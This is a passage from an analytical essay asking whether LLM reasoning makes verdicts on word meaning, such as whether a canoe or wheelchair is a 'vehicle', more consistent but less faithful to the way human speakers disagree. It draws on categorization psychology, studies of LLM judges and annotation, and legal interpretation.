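The same test would work well for word meaning. If a model says that a canoe is a vehicle because it carries people, that reason predicts that the model will also call the life raft and the baby carrier vehicles. Comparing such predictions with the model's verdicts on Tobia's other 24 objects would show how well its stated criterion predicts its use of the word, whether or not that criterion caused the verdict on the canoe.

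## Whether steadier verdicts are closer to ordinary usage

A model can give the same verdict however the question is worded, and reach it through the reasoning it states, but still be wrong about how people use the word. In borderline cases, it's not obvious what being right would mean, because people's own answers aren't stable.

### People who disagree with themselves

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had 30 Princeton undergraduates judge category membership for 540 pairs, such as "fruit" and "apple", and then judge them all again in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical each candidate was of its category. The categories included vehicles, kitchen utensils and sciences, with candidate sciences ranging from chemistry to advertising.

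The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers in both sessions. But on moderately typical items, such as bookends for "furniture", they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that everyday categories have no clear boundaries.

The second session matters because an even split can arise in two ways. Half of speakers might be sure that bookends are furniture and half sure that they aren't, or everyone might be undecided. The law of total variance can separate these possibilities, with people in place of wordings. If *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s chance of saying yes, that person gives different answers in two independent sessions with a chance of 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). So if *p̄* is the overall rate of yes and *r* is the share of people who change their answer,

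*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = *r*/2 + variance of *p*ᵢ across people

Suppose half of all answers are yes and 20% of people switch answers when asked again (both numbers are invented). The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.10 comes from people wavering and 0.15 from people disagreeing with each other. People who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, so a retest probably understates the wavering.

A model that classifies bookends as furniture in every run shows neither kind of variation, so its consistent answers misrepresent how people use the word "furniture".

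The human variation also has a pattern. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalyzed the 1978 data and found that the chance of people saying an item belongs to a category largely follows a threshold curve as its typicality rises. He attributed some of the deviations to unfamiliar items and to associations that affect typicality ratings but are unrelated to the category. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes another of his findings, that people barely accept sinks as kitchen utensils and barely reject tomatoes as vegetables.

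A simple model produces such a curve. Say that a candidate has similarity *s* to the category, and that a speaker says yes when *s* exceeds a threshold. If thresholds vary around an average *t* with standard deviation σ, then

P(yes) = Φ((*s* − *t*)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If reasoning makes a language model more consistent without changing its average threshold, the effect is like reducing σ. The table applies this to some of the percentages from Tobia's survey.

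| Object | People who said yes | With σ halved | With σ cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Carriage | 75% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| Wheelchair | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Canoe | 45% | 40% | 10% |
| Skateboard | 32% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| Drone | 19% | 4% | under 0.1% |

The model in the last column matches the majority verdict on every object, so it would get a perfect score on a test that checked only that. But it almost never calls a skateboard a vehicle, while nearly a third of people do. Its results for the wheelchair and the canoe also differ by 50 points, although the survey was too small to show whether people judge the two differently.

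### What a chain does to the spread

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, observed this kind of narrowing in models that grade text. (This is a different Wang from the one who proposed majority voting.) The models scored a single response from 1 to 9, scored two responses together, or picked the better of two, either immediately or after writing a short explanation. The researchers used the probability that the model gave to each possible judgment to calculate the standard deviation of its judgments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These are the results on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses with human preferences.

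| Model and task | Standard deviation, direct | Standard deviation, after an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring one response | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o, scoring two | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o, picking the better one | 0.114 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one response | 0.093 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring two | 0.092 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, picking the better one | 0.331 | 0.186 |

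The explanation reduced the spread in all six cases, and in all six on a second dataset, RewardBench.

Some of this narrowing comes from how the researchers measured it. Each model wrote one explanation, always choosing the most likely token, and the researchers looked at the probabilities that followed. In the earlier canoe example, the standard deviation of the verdict is about 0.22 after any one definition but 0.49 across all the definitions the model might write. If the researchers had sampled many explanations, the overall spread might have been as wide as before. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that the model loses its initial uncertainty by committing to one line of reasoning, and they note that they did not try combining many runs.

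The narrowing often made the grades less accurate. When the researchers used the average of the distribution as the score, grading without an explanation did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench, the small Llama model's accuracy at scoring single responses rose from 72.7% to 79.3% without the explanation. But explanations usually helped when the task was to pick the better of two responses.

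A wide spread in a model's verdicts is informative only if the spread is widest on the cases that divide people. On 961 pairs of responses that several people had judged, the correlation between human disagreement and GPT-4o's spread was between 0.24 and 0.27 when GPT-4o answered directly, and between 0.19 and 0.21 when it explained first. These correlations are weak, so the spread wouldn't be much use for finding contested cases. Grading responses is also a different task from deciding whether a word applies.

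### Predicting how people will divide

Ni and colleagues tested a more direct approach, asking models what share of people would apply a label. In one task, a model read a social media post and the guidelines given to human annotators, then estimated how many of the annotators would call the post hate speech. This is close to asking how many people in a crowd think a term covers a case. The other labels were three kinds of emotion and a preference between chatbot responses.

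The study compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models, in five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true shares. It covers only contested items, where between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority.

| What annotators judged | Ordinary model, direct | Ordinary model, chain of thought | Reasoning model |
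|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23.3 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Positive emotion | 29.4 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| Negative emotion | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.1 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22.3 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
| Better chatbot response | 27.2 | 20.2 | 24.0 |

Asking an ordinary model for a chain of thought improved its estimates in all five rows here. Ni and colleagues conclude that trained reasoning does harm, because on contested items the reasoning models won only 18% of matched comparisons with ordinary models. The reasoning models clearly did worse than ordinary models asked for a chain of thought. Their comparison with ordinary models answering directly is less clear. The reasoning models were closer in four of the five rows here, but further off in four of five when the prompt included worked examples. All but the largest reasoning model were distilled from another model's chains, so the study is weaker evidence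 about reinforcement learning itself.

All these errors are large. Because of how the researchers chose the items, guessing 50% every time would have been off by at most 17 points. That guess would fail badly on ordinary items, where people mostly agree, and the models had no information about which kind of item they were given. Still, an estimate that is 20 points off is little help to someone who needs to know whether speakers split evenly on a word.

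To find out why the reasoning models struggled, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases on which DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, had diverged. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1 focused on the guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while DeepSeek-V3 considered how people's backgrounds differ. The researchers suspect that this pattern comes from training on math and code, where each problem has one right answer. The sample is small, but the explanation would also fit a model that works out what "vehicle" strictly requires without accounting for people who read the word differently.

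Asking for the share also worked much better than counting verdicts. In one condition, the models named the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers used the frequency of each label as the estimate. On contested items, asking for the share came closer in 98% of comparisons. The comparison was rather uneven, because a model that correctly believes 60% of people would say yes should answer "yes" all ten times, for an estimate of 100%. Still, the result agrees with Engel and McAdams's finding that the prompt that came closest to the survey asked about other people's answers on a scale of phrases.

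Training on human labels helped more than any of these prompts. A small model that the researchers trained on thousands of labels was off by only 9 to 15 points on four of the five contested sets. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) similarly proposes training LLM judges to match the whole distribution of human evaluations instead of a single answer. Both methods need many human judgments, and nobody has thousands of survey responses about what counts as "landscaping".

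The instability itself may be an easier way to detect human disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders. In the studies where the coders were more reliable, the models' agreement with a coder averaged about 0.89 on clear texts but 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The drop is expected because people disagree about the ambiguous texts too. But for most models, small changes to the prompt also affected the labels significantly more on texts people disagreed about.

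A verdict that changes when the user rewords the question may therefore be a useful sign that people disagree about the case. If reasoning makes the verdict the same under every wording, the user loses that sign even though people disagree as much as before. GPT-5 may be an example, since its verdicts with reasoning were robust to rewording but could still differ from human consensus.

### When giving reasons makes judgment worse

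Giving reasons can also make people's judgments worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students compare brands of strawberry jam. Students who analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and those who analyzed their reasons or evaluated every attribute of every course also made choices further from expert opinion.

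Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons can do harm by drawing attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes can do harm by making the options seem more alike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that attitudes formed after reflection might be better informed, but argue that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences.

Something similar could happen with words. Someone asked why a canoe isn't a vehicle might say that it has no engine, because that difference is easy to name. But two thirds of people call a bicycle a vehicle, so lacking an engine can't be decisive for them. A model that writes out its reasons may likewise give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words.

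The comparison with jam is limited because there are experts on jam but none on ordinary meaning. If a speaker changes her mind about the canoe after thinking about it, her second answer is worse only if ordinary meaning is determined by what people say without reflecting.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in models by adapting six tasks on which psychologists had found that thinking makes people do worse. Some of the tasks resemble judgments about words much more than others do.

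| Task | Effect of chain of thought | Similarity to asking whether a word applies |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar, after 15 examples | GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% | Fairly close, because the category comes from examples without a stated rule |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles, most of which follow a rule | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list instead of 2.9 | Partial, because the exceptions are arbitrary |
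| Recognize a face | All six models scored lower | Little |
| Decide whether two statements contradict each other | GPT-4o rose from about 50% to between 74% and 94%, but some models fell | Close to undoing a "not" |
| Judge water levels in tilted cups | No clear change | Little |
| Choose the best of four apartments from many features | Mostly better | Partial, because it involves weighing features |

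The grammar task is the best evidence that reasoning can harm categorization. Reasoning lowered scores for most of the models, though not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36 points, is less convincing because it compares o1-preview's reasoning with GPT-4o's direct answers. The task is relevant to word meaning because speakers also learn words like "vehicle" mostly from examples, and few could state the rule they follow.

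In the vehicle task, the model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. It didn't have to decide whether anything was a vehicle. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and each vehicle had a unique license plate, so remembering the plates was enough to get every label right. When GPT-4o answered directly, it got them all right by the second or third pass. When it reasoned first, it still got only about eight of the ten right after 15 passes, presumably because it kept applying the 80% rule. Firmly instructing it to match the license plates fixed the problem.

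The baby carrier is likewise an exception to the rule that things that carry people are vehicles, so a model that reasons from the rule could misclassify it. But exceptions in ordinary language are rarely as arbitrary as license plate labels, and a model's training data includes far more than ten examples of "vehicle". The experiment makes this kind of error plausible for words but doesn't show that it happens.

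The models in that study are long out of date, but more recent tests also find mixed effects. According to *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helps with commonsense questions about social intent but hurts in some other categories, including one called "semantic scope trick", where the first intuition is sometimes correct. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that longer reasoning is associated with failure on questions about what other people believe or want. The extra reasoning probably caused some of the failures, since limiting its length reduced the problem, though harder questions may also lead to longer reasoning. Neither study tests judgments about whether a word applies to a case.

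### Two kinds of success on one case

Whether a steady verdict counts as success depends on the user's purpose. A user estimating ordinary meaning, as Newsom was, wants to know how speakers' answers are distributed, while one applying a rule wants to treat like cases alike and may accept a verdict that many speakers would dispute.

Let *p* be the share of people who say yes and *q* the share of the model's runs that end in yes. Three quantities matter:

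- The gap between the model and people is |*p* − *q*|.
- Two runs give the same verdict with a chance of *q*² + (1 − *q*)².
- A verdict matches the answer of a randomly chosen speaker with a chance of *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

The table applies them to a case at 50% assent, which is almost exactly where the wheelchair stands.

| What the model does | Gap from people | Two identical cases get the same verdict | Verdict matches a random speaker |
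|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes in half of its runs | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| Always says yes | 50 points | 100% | 50% |
| Always says no | 50 points | 100% | 50% |

Only the model in the top row is useful for estimating ordinary meaning, and only if it is run enough times to show how its answers split. A single answer from it is as misleading as an answer from the other models.

The same model would be a poor choice for a park keeper enforcing a ban on vehicles, because it might admit one person in a wheelchair and turn away another in an identical one. Either of the other two models would treat them equally. Consistency also doesn't reduce agreement with individual speakers, because when people are evenly split, any verdict matches half of them.

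When speakers are unevenly split, a model that imitates the split agrees with individual speakers less often than one that always gives the majority answer. If 70% of people say yes, a model that says yes in 70% of its runs matches a random speaker 58% of the time, while one that always says yes matches 70% of the time. But the second model's answers don't show that 30% of speakers disagree. Ni and colleagues make a similar point about a case with a 60–40 split. A model that predicts the majority's label with complete confidence is perfectly calibrated about that label, but its prediction doesn't reflect the disagreement.

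The park keeper has a good argument for consistency. People can plan around a settled verdict, unlike a random one, even if half of them would have chosen differently. The argument weakens as fewer people agree with the verdict, since a rule that always treated crutches as vehicles would be predictable but absurd.

A model can also give the same verdict on each case every time and still treat similar cases differently. If it always admits wheelchairs and always refuses mobility scooters, its verdicts on each have no within-prompt or between-prompt variation, but someone could reasonably question the difference in treatment. Testing for this requires comparing verdicts across similar cases.

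Scale makes consistency riskier as well as more useful. If many adjudicators decide a borderline question separately, their disagreement shows that the rule is unclear. If one model decides every claim, all the claimants get the same answer, and nothing in the record shows that the decision was close. On the other hand, a single consistent policy is easier to notice and reverse than scattered decisions.

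One answer doesn't have to serve both goals. A user could ask the model how people would divide over a word's meaning, then apply a tie-breaking rule chosen in advance. American courts often do something like this with insurance policies, reading ambiguous wording against the insurer who wrote it. Evidence that half of speakers think a policy covers a claim could decide the case for the policyholder, while a model's consistent "no" would favor the insurer.

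The estimate is the weak part of this plan. Chain-of-thought estimates on Ni and colleagues' contested items were typically off by 20 points. An error of that size would put the estimate for the wheelchair at about 30% or 70%, and a court could easily conclude from either figure that the word was clear.
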